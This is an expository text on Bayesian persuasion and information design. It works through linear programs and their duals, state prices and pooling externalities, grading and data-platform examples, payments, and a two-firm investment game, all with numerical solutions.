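The designer's payoff v appears in none of the constraints, so replacing the government with another designer only rotates the lines. A regulator who wants good projects to go ahead and bad ones to stop chooses full disclosure, and a designer who opposes all investment reveals nothing. A rival who gains 1 when the firm invests in the bad state and loses c when it invests in the good state gets ½(0.55 − c) at the government's optimum. The rival would therefore choose the government's policy if c is below 0.55 and reveal nothing if c is above it. If c is exactly 0.55, the rival gains what the firm loses, and every point on the slanted side is equally good for the rival.

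Bergemann and Morris recommend solving information design problems by first finding the feasible set and then choosing the best point in it.

### Why the receiver ends up certain or indifferent

Under the optimal rule in the investment example, a firm told "do not invest" is certain that the state is bad, and a firm told "invest" is exactly indifferent. Otherwise, the government could increase investment by changing the rule slightly. If the firm sometimes stayed out in the good state, the government could recommend investing there instead, which would also make the recommendation more credible. If the firm strictly preferred to invest when told to, the government could recommend investing slightly more often in the bad state, and the firm would still comply.

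Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of these facts. Suppose the designer likes one action least in every state. If the receiver takes that action under an optimal rule, she has ruled out every state in which another action would have been better for her. The result about indifference holds when the designer gains from persuasion and the receiver's belief gives every state positive probability, or when the receiver takes an action the designer cannot improve on. It also requires ruling out the coincidence that the designer is indifferent between two of the actions the rule induces.

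Dughmi and Xu's example of a financial adviser and an investor falls outside these conditions. There are two stocks, and each is independently of type L, M or H with equal probability. The investor cares only about short-term returns, which are, say, 0 for L, 1.1 for M and 2 for H. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for M and 0 for the other types. The program has nine states, two actions, 18 variables and two obedience constraints. Under full disclosure, the investor chooses an M stock a third of the time, because the investor takes an H stock whenever there is one. With no information, the investor also chooses an M stock a third of the time.

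The adviser can do better by recommending the M stock when there is exactly one and otherwise choosing at random. When the recommended stock is the only M, the other is L or H with equal probability, so it returns 1 on average, against 1.1 for the recommended one. In all other cases the two stocks have the same expected return, so overall the investor strictly prefers to obey. The adviser's payoff is 5/9, the probability that at least one stock is an M, so no rule could do better. The obedience constraints do not bind because the adviser already gets its highest possible payoff and would gain nothing by using up the slack.

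### How many recommendations the designer needs

If a linear program has an optimal solution and its variables cannot be negative, it has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set, called a basic solution. At a basic solution, the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations plus the number of binding inequalities. The investment example has two prior constraints and one binding obedience constraint, and three of its four variables are positive. The car example has four prior constraints and one binding obedience constraint, so at most five variables are positive. Each of the four states needs at least one positive variable, so the seller has to randomize in at most one state. Kamenica notes that with a continuum of states and finitely many actions, the designer can do equally well without randomizing.

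The designer never needs more recommendations than there are states, and cannot use more than there are actions. To see the first bound, suppose the designer keeps the beliefs produced by an optimal rule but chooses again how often each one occurs. The weights must be nonnegative and the beliefs must average to the prior, which gives one equation per state. Any such weights satisfy obedience, since each action is still optimal at its own belief. This linear program has |Ω| equations, so it has an optimal basic solution in which at most |Ω| of the beliefs have positive weight.

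For example, the rating agency from the previous section issues three ratings, strong, fair and poor, which produce beliefs of 1, 2/3 and 0 that the state is good. The firm invests 65% of the time. If the agency wanted to maximize investment using only these three beliefs, it would drop "strong" and rate the firm fair with probability 0.75 and poor with probability 0.25. The average belief would still be one half, and investment would rise to 75%. Lowering the belief after "fair" from 2/3 to the firm's threshold of 0.645 would add the last 2.5 percentage points, for a maximum of 77.5%.

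The number of states bounds the number of signals the designer needs in a wider range of problems than the number of actions does. *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions* (2019) derives the bound by states for problems in which payoffs depend only on the expected value of a numerical state. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) applies it to receivers who are not risk-neutral. Recommending an action to these receivers may not be enough, but the designer can recommend a belief instead, and needs no more recommended beliefs than there are states.

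The best-known alternative to the recommendation program, called concavification, lets the designer choose the beliefs as well as the weights. For each belief μ, let v̂(μ) be the designer's expected payoff when the receiver acts on that belief. In the investment example, v̂ is 0 below 0.645 and 1 from there on. The designer's highest expected payoff from splitting the prior into several beliefs is the height, at the prior, of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v̂. Here that function is a straight line rising from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.645, and its height at the prior of one half is 0.775. A graph of the two functions shows when information helps the designer, but it can be drawn only with two or three states. The recommendation program also works with more states, as long as the states and actions can be listed.

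### A school and an employer who also interviews

The receiver in these examples knows nothing beyond the prior. *Optimal information disclosure: A linear programming approach* (Kolotilin, 2018) gives an example where she has private information that the designer cannot see. A school chooses a grading policy to maximize the chance that an employer hires its student. The student is a "peach" with probability 0.2 and otherwise a "lemon". The employer gains 1 from hiring a peach and loses 1 from hiring a lemon, so it hires if the chance of a peach is at least 0.5. After seeing the grade, the employer interviews the student. The interview is positive with probability p for a peach and 1 − p for a lemon, where p is between 0.5 and 1.

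There are three useful recommendations, which correspond to grades. A means "hire whatever the interview says", B means "hire if the interview is positive", and C means "do not hire". To earn its recommendation as cheaply as possible, each grade should be just convincing enough. After an A, an employer with a negative interview must be exactly indifferent, which requires the grade alone to put the chance of a peach at p. After a B, the employer with a positive interview must be indifferent, so the grade puts the chance at 1 − p. After a C, the student is certainly a lemon. A student with a B passes the interview with probability (1 − p)p + p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p), so the school's program is to

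maximize Pr(A) + 2p(1 − p) Pr(B)
subject to p Pr(A) + (1 − p) Pr(B) = 0.2,
Pr(A) + Pr(B) + Pr(C) = 1,

with no probability negative. The first constraint works like a budget. The school has 0.2 peaches per student to spend, and an A costs p of them while a B costs 1 − p. An A therefore buys 1/p hires per unit of budget, and a B buys 2p. The A is the better purchase when 1/p > 2p, which means p < 1/√2, or about 0.707.

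This gives three regimes. If p is below 1/√2, the school gives an A to a share 0.2/p of its students and a C to the rest. Every A student is hired, so the school's payoff is 0.2/p. Between 1/√2 and 4/5, it gives a B to a share 0.2/(1 − p) and a C to the rest, for a payoff of 2p(1 − p) × 0.2/(1 − p) = 0.4p. At p = 4/5 every student gets a B, so the grades reveal nothing. Above 4/5, giving everyone a B does not use up the budget, so the school raises some of the B's to A's. The share of A's is (p − 0.8)/(2p − 1).

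In the first two regimes, every peach and some lemons get the higher of the two grades in use, which Kolotilin describes as grade inflation. The inflation is more severe in the second regime, where the higher grade persuades only employers who also liked the interview. In the third regime, some peaches get the lower grade and some lemons get the higher one.

| Interview precision p | Share of students with each grade | School's payoff | Employer's payoff | School's payoff if it could see the interview |
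|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% A, 60% C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 33% A, 67% C | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 29% A, 71% C | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 80% B, 20% C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 100% B | 0.32 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 12.5% A, 87.5% B | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Between p = 0.7 and p = 0.8, a better interview helps the school and hurts the employer, the opposite of what one would expect. The school's payoff rises because, in the middle regime, the interview helps persuade the employer to hire. Every peach gets a B, and a share p of them pass the interview. An employer who sees a B and a positive interview is exactly indifferent, so half of all those hired are peaches, and the school places two students for every peach that passes. More peaches pass when the interview is more reliable.

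The employer loses because the school changes whom it tries to convince. When interviews are poor, the school aims its grades at the employer who has had a negative one. An A strong enough to convince that employer is more than strong enough for one who has had a positive interview, who then strictly prefers to hire and earns a positive expected payoff. So the indifference result can fail when the receiver has private information. The employer's payoff in this regime is 0.4 − 0.2/p, which approaches 0.117 as p approaches 1/√2. Just past that point, the school switches to convincing only the employer with a positive interview and leaves it indifferent, so the employer's payoff drops to zero. Above p = 4/5 the payoff is p − 0.8, which is what the employer would earn from the interview without grades. The interview must be right about 92% of the time before the employer does better than it did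 just before the switch. Kolotilin suggests that unreliable job interviews may benefit employers by pushing schools towards more informative grades.

This is consistent with the earlier result that more information for the players can only shrink the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, because that result assumes the designer can see what the players know. The last column of the table gives the payoff of a school that sees what the employer knows. It could match every peach with a lemon separately among students with good and bad interviews, placing 40% of all students for any p up to 4/5 and a share 1.2 − p beyond that. Its payoff never rises with p and the employer's never falls, so the reversal requires information that is private to the receiver.

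Kolotilin shows that private information never makes the receiver worse off or the designer better off than if the receiver were uninformed, and that full information is best for the receiver and worst for the designer. Between these extremes, it is common to find cases where more information helps the designer and hurts the receiver. Whenever there are two states, the receiver would not act unaided, and the designer wants her to act in both states, there is a pair of binary signals for which the designer prefers the receiver to have the more informative one and the receiver would be better off with the less informative one.

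## The dual program: prices for states and multipliers for deviations

The investment example was easy to solve by hand because we could see in advance which constraint would bind. In a larger problem, we need the dual program to show that a recommendation rule is optimal. Its multipliers also measure what each state is worth to the designer and how much the designer loses because the receiver is free to disobey.

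### Deriving the dual

Each constraint of the recommendation program gets a multiplier. The prior constraint for state ω gets a state price γ(ω), which can have either sign. The obedience constraint that compares a recommended action a with an alternative a′ gets an obedience multiplier λ(a′|a), which cannot be negative. Adding the weighted constraints to the designer's payoff gives

The Lagrangian of the sender's problem, with multipliers λ(a′|a) ≥ 0 on the obedience constraints and γ(ω) on the constraints that π match the prior μ0, is Σ_{a, ω} v(a, ω) π(a, ω) + Σ_{a, a′} λ(a′|a) Σ_ω [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] π(a, ω) + Σ_ω γ(ω) [μ0(ω) − Σ_a π(a, ω)].

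If π is an obedient rule that matches the prior, the second term is at least zero and the third is exactly zero. The whole expression is therefore at least as large as the designer's payoff from π. Collecting everything that multiplies the same π(a, ω) turns it into

Σ_ω γ(ω) μ0(ω) + Σ_{a, ω} π(a, ω) {v(a, ω) + Σ_{a′≠a} λ(a′|a) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] − γ(ω)}.

If none of the terms in curly brackets is positive, the second sum cannot be positive either, and Σ γ(ω) μ0(ω) is an upper bound on what any obedient rule can achieve. The dual program looks for the lowest such bound:

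minimize Σ_ω γ(ω) μ0(ω)
subject to γ(ω) ≥ v(a, ω) + Σ_{a′≠a} λ(a′|a) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] for every a and ω,
λ(a′|a) ≥ 0 for every a and a′ ≠ a.

The obedience multipliers are missing from the objective because the right-hand side of every obedience constraint is zero, so they matter only through the constraints. Once we fix them, the best price for a state is the largest right-hand side among its constraints:

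γ(ω) = max_a {v(a, ω) + Σ_{a′≠a} λ(a′|a) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)]}.

Solving the dual therefore reduces to choosing λ. The next section covers problems with several players, where each player's deviations have their own multipliers.

### The dual of the investment example

Let λ be the multiplier on the recommendation to invest and κ the multiplier on the recommendation not to invest. The dual has four constraints:

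γ(B) ≥ 1 − λ (invest, bad state)
γ(B) ≥ κ (do not invest, bad state)
γ(G) ≥ 1 + 0.55λ (invest, good state)
γ(G) ≥ −0.55κ (do not invest, good state)

A positive κ can only raise γ(B), so we set κ = 0. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the bound ½γ(B) + ½γ(G) equals 1 − 0.225λ. At λ = 0 the bound is trivial, because no probability exceeds 1. Beyond λ = 1, γ(B) cannot fall below zero while γ(G) keeps rising, so the bound gets worse. The best choice is therefore λ = 1, with state prices of 0 for the bad state and 1.55 for the good one. The bound is then ½ × 1.55 = 0.775. The government's rule in the previous section achieved this probability of investment, so it is optimal.

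Complementary slackness, the condition that links optimal solutions of the two programs, holds line by line:

| Recommendation | State | Probability under the rule | Right side of the dual constraint | State price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | Bad | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not invest | Bad | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Invest | Good | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Do not invest | Good | 0 | 0 | 1.55 |

The dual constraint holds with equality for every combination of state and recommendation that has positive probability under the rule, and it is slack only for the one combination that never occurs. The obedience constraints also satisfy complementary slackness. The firm is indifferent when told "invest", and that constraint has a positive multiplier. When told "do not invest", the firm strictly prefers to obey, and the multiplier is zero.

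One can also work backwards from the rule to the multipliers. In the bad state, the government gives each recommendation with positive probability, so both constraints for that state must hold with equality. Hence 1 − λ = κ = 0.

The multiplier λ = 1 is the rate at which the probability of investment rises with the expected loss the firm tolerates on the recommendation to invest. If the firm tolerated an expected loss of 0.01, the government could raise the probability of recommending investment in the bad state by 0.01, and the probability of investment would rise by 0.01.

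### Direct payoffs and pooling externalities

State prices are easiest to interpret if we replace probabilities with numbers of projects. If the government has 500 good projects and 500 bad ones, the firm invests in 775 of them. One more good project raises investment by 1.55 projects, because the firm invests in the new project and the government can also persuade it to invest in 0.55 more bad ones. One more bad project adds nothing, since the government already turns away 225 bad ones.

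Several economists had used the dual to find optimal information policies, including Simone Galperti and Jacopo Perego in their working paper *A Dual Perspective on Information Design* (dated November 2018 on Perego's Columbia Business School page). In *The Value of Data Records*, Galperti, Levkun and Perego (2022) study the state prices themselves. Their designer is an online platform that holds a data record on each buyer and decides what to tell a seller. A record's type serves as the state, the number of records of each type replaces the prior, and the state price is what one record of that type is worth to the platform.

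They split this price into two parts:

γ(ω) = direct payoff + pooling externality.

The direct payoff is the designer's average payoff in state ω under the optimal rule. The externality is the average, over the recommendations made in that state, of Σ_{a′} λ(a′|a) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)]. In the investment example, the firm invests in 55% of bad projects, so a bad project has a direct payoff of 0.55, an externality of −0.55 and a price of 0. A good project has a direct payoff of 1, an externality of 0.55 and a price of 1.55.

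The externality measures how one record changes what the designer earns on the others. The firm accepts 275 bad projects because 500 good ones make the advice credible. If there is one more bad project, the government can still get only 275 accepted, now out of 501. Each of the other bad projects becomes slightly less likely to be accepted, and these losses add up to about 0.55. This happens because the government pools the bad projects, even if none of them carries information about another.

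Summed over all records, the prices and the direct payoffs both equal the designer's total payoff, so the externalities sum to zero. If one type of record has a negative externality, another type must have a positive one. A platform that values records only by their direct payoffs will undervalue the types that make its advice credible.

Galperti and colleagues also read λ(a′|a) as the stake in a bet between the designer and the receiver. Each time the receiver follows a, the designer wins, per unit of stake, what the receiver would have gained by switching to a′, or loses what the receiver would have lost by switching. With a stake of 1, the government wins 1 on each bad project that the firm accepts and loses 0.55 on each good one. The government breaks even over 275 bad projects and 500 good ones.

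The price of a record is never below its full-disclosure payoff, which is what the designer would earn on it if the receiver knew its type. If full disclosure is optimal, every price equals that payoff and all externalities are zero. This is true for the regulator in the previous section, who wants good projects to go ahead and bad ones to stop, whatever the mix of projects. Galperti and colleagues prove that if full disclosure is optimal for one database that contains every type, it is optimal for all databases. Externalities are also zero when the data holder also takes the action, because there is nobody to persuade.

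Otherwise prices depend on the mix of types. If we hold the numbers of all other types fixed, the price of a type never rises as it becomes more common, and it approaches the full-disclosure payoff as the type's share of the total approaches one. Galperti and colleagues call this the scarcity principle. With 500 good projects and fewer than 275 bad ones, the firm invests in every project without advice, and each bad project has a price of 1. Once there are more than 275 bad projects, their price drops to 0 and the price of a good one rises from 1 to 1.55.

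Differences in prices also show when two designers would gain by merging their stocks. Suppose one government agency has 500 good projects and 100 bad ones, and another has 100 good and 500 bad. Separately they get the firm to invest in 600 and 155 projects, or 755 in all. Together they have 600 of each kind and get it to invest in 930, because the first agency has more good projects than it needs to make its advice credible. If the two agencies' prices are the same, merging brings no gain.

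### A platform that wants buyers to pay less

The main application in *The Value of Data Records* is a price discrimination problem that Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris had studied. A platform knows what a seller's product is worth to each buyer and sorts the buyers into segments. The seller, who has no production costs, sees only each buyer's segment and sets a price for that buyer. Suppose the platform cares only about consumer surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what they pay for it.

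Suppose that 1, 1, 3 and 1 buyers have valuations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, with buyers counted in thousands so that half a buyer makes sense. A seller who charges everyone the same price earns 6 at a price of 1, 10 at 2, 12 at 3 and 4 at 4, so the best uniform price is 3. Only the buyer with valuation 4 gains, so consumer surplus is 1. Under full disclosure, the seller charges each buyer their valuation, and consumer surplus is zero.

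The most the platform can achieve is 4. If every buyer bought, the total surplus would be 1 + 2 + 9 + 4 = 16. The seller can always ignore the segments and charge 3, which earns 12, so buyers cannot end up with more than 16 − 12 = 4. The following segments reach that limit:

| Price in the segment | Buyers with valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | Valuation 3 | Valuation 4 | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
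|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |

In the first two segments the seller would earn exactly as much by charging 3, and the third segment already has that price. These are the binding obedience constraints. Dividing the surplus of each type by its number of buyers gives the direct payoffs, and the dual gives the prices:

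| Valuation | Number of buyers | Direct payoff | Externality | Price of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Buyers with valuations 1 and 2 get no surplus, but the platform needs them to persuade the seller to lower any price. A new buyer with valuation 2 adds 2 to the total surplus and nothing to the profit at a uniform price of 3, so consumers as a group gain 2. This buyer's record therefore has the highest dual price. A new buyer with valuation 3 adds 3 to both the total surplus and that profit, so the record is worth nothing to the platform.

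The split between direct payoff and externality depends on which optimal segmentation is chosen. In another optimal segmentation, half of the buyers with valuation 4 pay a price of 1 and the other half pay 2. Their direct payoff then averages 2.5 and their externality −1.5, but the price of the record is still 1.

Galperti and colleagues find the prices without working out any segments. When a buyer with valuation ω pays a price a ≤ ω, the platform's payoff is ω − a, and the dual constraint is

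γ(ω) ≥ ω − a + Σ_{a′} λ(a′|a) [a − (a′ if a′ ≤ ω, otherwise 0)].

(The term for a′ = a is zero, so including it does no harm.) The platform will probably want to put buyers of the same type in segments with different prices. The constraint must then hold with equality for several prices a at once, so its right-hand side should not depend on a. Raising a by 1 lowers ω − a by 1, and the multipliers can offset this if they sum to 1 for every a. This suggests using the same weights λ(a′) for every recommended price. With that guess, a drops out:

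γ(ω) = ω − Σ_{a′ ≤ ω} a′ λ(a′).

The sum of these prices over all buyers is the total surplus of 16 minus a weighted average of the profits from the four uniform prices, which are 6, 10, 12 and 4. The dual minimizes this difference, so all the weight goes on the largest profit, and the result is 16 − 12 = 4. The record prices are then 1, 2, 0 and 1.

Other weights also satisfy the dual constraints and give valid but looser bounds. For example, putting all the weight on a price of 2 gives a bound of 6. Guessing the original weights required some idea of what an optimal segmentation would look like, but the proof of optimality doesn't depend on that idea, because the segments in the first table attain the bound those weights give.

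The same method works when the platform puts weight r on the seller's profit and 1 − r on consumer surplus. If r is below ½, the multipliers sum to 1 − 2r. At r = ¼, the four record prices are 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.5, and the total over all buyers is 6. If r is ½ or above, the multipliers are zero, full disclosure is optimal, and the price of each record is rω.

The scarcity principle also needs more care in this example than it did with two states. Galperti and colleagues state it for any two databases in which a type has different shares, but it can fail if the mix of the other types changes too. In a database with four buyers of valuation 1 for every buyer of valuation 4, the best uniform price is 1, so a record with valuation 4 has a price of 3. Such records have a price of only 1 in the database above, even though they are scarcer there, making up a sixth of the records instead of a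 fifth.

These prices could inform disputes over whether platforms should pay people for their data. If a court divided the platform's gains according to the direct payoffs, buyers with valuations 1 and 2 would get nothing, even though their records generate three quarters of the total. Galperti and colleagues offer the prices as a benchmark for such awards and leave open whether a court should follow it. The prices measure only the platform's gains, and they are calculated on the assumption that the platform commits to its segments and has no competitor.

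The platform may also be able to improve some of its records. Suppose 10 buyers have valuation 1, 12 have valuation 2, and 8 have valuation 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1. The highest possible consumer surplus is 13.2. If the platform learns the valuation of each of the 8 uncertain buyers separately, the surplus remains 13.2, because the platform would withhold the new information from the seller. In general, learning about records one by one never hurts the designer. But if the 8 buyers all have the same valuation, and the platform and the seller both learn what it is, the expected surplus falls to 10.8, because the seller knows more about the database as a whole.

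### State prices and the concave closure

State prices can also be read off the graph used in concavification. The graph plots v̂, the designer's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief, and its concave closure, which is Kamenica and Gentzkow's term for the smallest concave function nowhere below v̂. In the investment example, the closure rises in a straight line up to the firm's threshold of 0.645. If we extend that line to belief 1, it reaches a height of 1.55. The state prices are the line's heights at beliefs 0 and 1, which are 0 and 1.55.

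Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, prove that this holds generally. The optimal prices define a hyperplane (a line with two states, a plane with three) that touches the concave closure at the prior and is never below it. The price of a state is the height of the hyperplane at the belief that assigns probability one to that state.

To see the link with the finite dual, take any prices and multipliers that satisfy its constraints, and a belief μ at which the receiver chooses action a. Multiplying the constraints for a by μ(ω) and adding over states gives

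Σ_ω γ(ω) μ(ω) ≥ Σ_ω v(a, ω) μ(ω) + Σ_{a′} λ(a′|a) Σ_ω [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] μ(ω).

The last term is not negative, because a is the receiver's best action at μ. The hyperplane with heights γ(ω) is therefore at least as high as v̂ at every belief. Conversely, if a hyperplane is nowhere below v̂, Farkas' lemma gives suitable multipliers. We can therefore state the dual without obedience multipliers, as the problem of finding the hyperplane that is lowest at the prior among all those that are nowhere below v̂. Concavification reaches the same value from below by averaging points on the graph of v̂.

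As in the workshop example, prices are not unique at a kink. The concave closure has a kink at a prior of 0.645, where the price of the bad state can be any number from 0 to 1.

Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret the two programs as the problems of a producer and a wholesaler. The producer owns a stock of states, in the proportions given by the prior. To induce a belief μ, the producer uses up states in the proportions μ and earns v̂(μ). The wholesaler wants to buy the whole stock as cheaply as possible, at prices that leave the producer no reason to keep any of it. Under the optimal prices, the states used to induce any belief cost at least what that belief earns, and the producer induces only beliefs for which the two are equal. At a belief of 0.645, the states cost 0.645 × 1.55 = 1, which is what the government earns when the firm invests. At the prior, they cost 0.775 and earn nothing,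 so revealing nothing is not optimal.

Full disclosure is optimal exactly when v̂ is nowhere above the hyperplane through its values at the certain beliefs. In the investment example this hyperplane is the line from 0 to 1, and v̂ jumps above it at 0.645, so full disclosure is not optimal. Revealing nothing is optimal exactly when some hyperplane touches v̂ at the prior and is nowhere below v̂, which in the example requires a prior of at least 0.645. Both conditions assume that optimal prices exist. With finitely many states, they exist if the prior gives every state positive probability, but a continuum of states requires a further condition.

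### Adding payments

So far the designer could not pay anyone. Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*, let the designer promise a payment to a receiver who follows the recommendation, measuring all payoffs in money. A receiver who disobeys gets nothing. Let P(a) be the payment for following a multiplied by the probability of recommending a. The designer's objective falls by the sum of the P(a), and each obedience constraint for a becomes easier to satisfy by the amount P(a). When we form the upper bound as before, P(a) appears in it with the coefficient

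Σ_{a′≠a} λ(a′|a) − 1.

If this coefficient were positive, ever larger payments would make the bound infinite. When the designer can pay but not charge, the multipliers for each recommended action must therefore sum to at most 1. If the designer can also charge, a negative coefficient would make the bound infinite too, so the sum must be exactly 1. The sum of the multipliers on a measures the designer's gain per unit when obedience to a becomes slightly easier to secure. Payments ease obedience one for one, so this gain cannot exceed 1.

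In the investment example, the multiplier on "invest" is already 1 without payments, so the government is indifferent between paying and not paying. It could reveal nothing and pay the firm 0.225 to invest every time, for a net payoff of 1 − 0.225 = 0.775, the same as without payments. If each investment were worth 2 to the government, the multiplier without payments would be 2 and the payoff 1.55. Allowing payments would make the cap of 1 bind, and paying for investment every time would raise the payoff to 1.775. If each investment were worth 0.5, the government would never pay.

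| Payments the government can use | Condition on the multipliers | Multiplier on "invest" | Multiplier on "do not invest" | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 0 | 0.775 |
| Payments to the firm only | Each at most 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.775 |
| Payments and charges that balance on average | Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8875 |
| Any payments and charges | Each exactly 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.275 |

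The last two rows are hard to take literally. With unrestricted charges, the government reveals the state, charges the firm 0.55 for investing in a good project, and charges it 1 for staying out of a bad one. The firm pays the second charge because its only other choice is to invest in the bad project and lose 1. It loses 0.5 on average and would prefer not to deal with the government at all. Dughmi and colleagues point out that charges make sense when the designer controls access to the actions, as the manager of an investment fund does.

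Charges are still instructive because they determine the multipliers. With two actions, both multipliers equal 1 whatever the prior, and the optimal rule recommends the action with the highest v + 2u in every state. The rule does not maximize v + u, the total to be shared, because the designer can charge the receiver only for the difference between following a recommendation and taking the other action. Suppose that in some state the receiver gains d more from a than from b. Recommending a instead of b in that state raises the advantage of following a by d. It also raises the advantage of following b by d, because it removes a case in which following b was a mistake. The designer can charge for both improvements, so the receiver's payoff counts twice. In an example by Dughmi and colleagues, each of two actions gives the designer 0 or 1 and the receiver 0 or 1, independently and with equal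 probability. Maximizing v + u earns the designer 17/16, and maximizing v + 2u earns 18/16.

The dual is also simple when there are n interchangeable actions, as with the two stocks in the financial adviser example. All the obedience multipliers can then take a single value λ, and without payments the optimal rule recommends the action with the highest v + nλu. At λ = 0 this is the designer's favourite action, and as λ grows it becomes the receiver's. The optimal λ is the smallest at which the receiver will obey, provided the designer breaks ties in the right way. For the adviser it is 0, because the investor strictly prefers to obey even at λ = 0. If the adviser can also pay the investor, and the stocks' returns are independent, either payments are of no use or the optimal rule maximizes v + [n/(n − 1)]u.

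Payments can also replace the commitment that persuasion assumes. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies a sender who cannot commit to an information structure but can sign contracts that depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which later becomes verifiable. The sender announces a lottery over such contracts, privately draws one, learns the state and then sends a message. In the sender's best equilibrium, the sender's payoff equals that of persuasion with non-negative payments. If the contracts can only destroy the sender's money, not transfer it, the payoff equals that of ordinary persuasion.

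In the investment example, the government draws one of two contracts at random. With probability 0.45, it draws a contract that destroys more than 1 unit of its own money if the firm invests and the project turns out to be bad, and it recommends investing only if the project is good. With probability 0.55, it draws an empty contract and always recommends investing. The firm knows these probabilities but not which contract was drawn. It hears "invest" for every good project and 55% of the bad ones, just as under the optimal test, so it invests when told to, and the government never has to destroy any money.

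## The program and its dual with several players

With several players, an action profile a = (a_1, …, a_n) takes the place of the single action, and each player has their own obedience constraints. The designer chooses π(a, ω) to

maximize Σ_{a, ω} v(a, ω) π(a, ω)

subject to

Σ_{a_−i, ω} [u_i(a_i, a_−i, ω) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i, ω)] π(a, ω) ≥ 0 for every i, a_i and a_i′ ≠ a_i,
Σ_a π(a, ω) = μ0(ω) for every ω,
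π(a, ω) ≥ 0 for every a and ω.

Give each obedience constraint a multiplier λ_i(a_i′|a_i) and each state a price γ(ω). The same steps as for one receiver then lead to the dual:

minimize Σ_ω γ(ω) μ0(ω)
subject to γ(ω) ≥ v(a, ω) + Σ_i Σ_{a_i′≠a_i} λ_i(a_i′|a_i) [u_i(a, ω) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i, ω)] for every a and ω,
λ_i(a_i′|a_i) ≥ 0 for every i, a_i and a_i′ ≠ a_i.

The sum has a separate term for each player because each obedience constraint covers a deviation by one player while everyone else obeys. No constraint covers joint deviations, so the dual has no multipliers for them. λ_i cannot depend on the state or the other players' actions, because player i knows neither when choosing.

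The right-hand side of the dual constraint can be read as the payoff of one imaginary agent who sees the state, controls every player's action, and earns the designer's payoff plus the weighted deviation terms. The state price γ(ω) is the most this agent can earn in state ω. Smolin and Yamashita (2022) build on a similar idea for games with a continuum of actions, where an information structure is optimal if a principal could also bring about its equilibrium by contracting with an agent. The dual has one constraint for each action profile and state, so it grows quickly with the number of players.

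### Two firms

Suppose two firms face the investment decision from the earlier sections, and each earns an extra ε if both invest. A firm that invests alone still gets −1 in the bad state and 0.55 in the good one. ε might be positive if the firms share suppliers and negative if they compete for the same customers. The government maximizes the expected number of investing firms. Bergemann and Morris introduce this game in their survey.

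It is enough to look at rules that treat the firms alike, because the government can average any rule with its mirror image. Let p_B be the probability that a given firm invests in the bad state, and r_B the probability that both do. For ε near zero, both firms should always invest in the good state. The obedience constraint for "invest" then simplifies to

p_B ≤ 0.55 + ε(1 + r_B).

If ε is positive, joint investment in the bad state makes the recommendation easier to follow, so the government raises r_B to its maximum, p_B. If ε is negative, the government wants the firms to invest separately in the bad state.

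At ε = 0.1, setting r_B = p_B gives p_B = 0.65/0.9, or about 0.722. The firms always do the same thing, so the government can announce its recommendation publicly. The expected number of investing firms is 1 + 0.722 = 1.722. At ε = −0.1, setting r_B = 0 gives p_B = 0.45. In the bad state, exactly one firm invests with probability 0.9 and neither does with probability 0.1. The expected number of investing firms over both states is 1.45, and the government must make its recommendations privately. At ε = 0, the problem splits into two copies of the one-firm problem, and the value is 2 × 0.775 = 1.55.

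We can check these answers with the dual by putting the same multiplier λ on "invest" for both firms and zero on "do not invest". The second multiplier is zero because a firm that hears "do not invest" knows that the state is bad and strictly prefers to obey. In the bad state, the right-hand side of the dual constraint is 2 − 2(1 − ε)λ if both firms invest, 1 − λ if one does, and 0 if neither does. In the good state, its largest value is 2 + 2(0.55 + ε)λ, when both invest.

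| | ε = −0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the bad state that both invest | 0 | 0.1 to 0.55 | 0.722 |
| … that exactly one invests | 0.9 | 0.9 to 0 | 0 |
| … that neither invests | 0.1 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.278 |
| Multiplier λ | 1 | 1 | 1.111 |
| Right side of the dual constraint, bad state, both invest | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| … exactly one invests | 0 | 0 | −0.111 |
| … neither invests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
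| Price of the bad state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of the good state | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.444 |
| Dual bound = expected number of investing firms | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.722 |

In each column the bound is half the price of the good state and equals what the rule achieves, so all three rules are optimal. At ε = 0.1, the right side of the dual constraint for a single investor in the bad state is below the state price, so by complementary slackness no optimal rule has one firm investing alone. At ε = −0.1, the same reasoning rules out joint investment in the bad state. At ε = 0, all three right sides equal the price, and the government can correlate the two firms' recommendations in any way that keeps p_B at 0.55.

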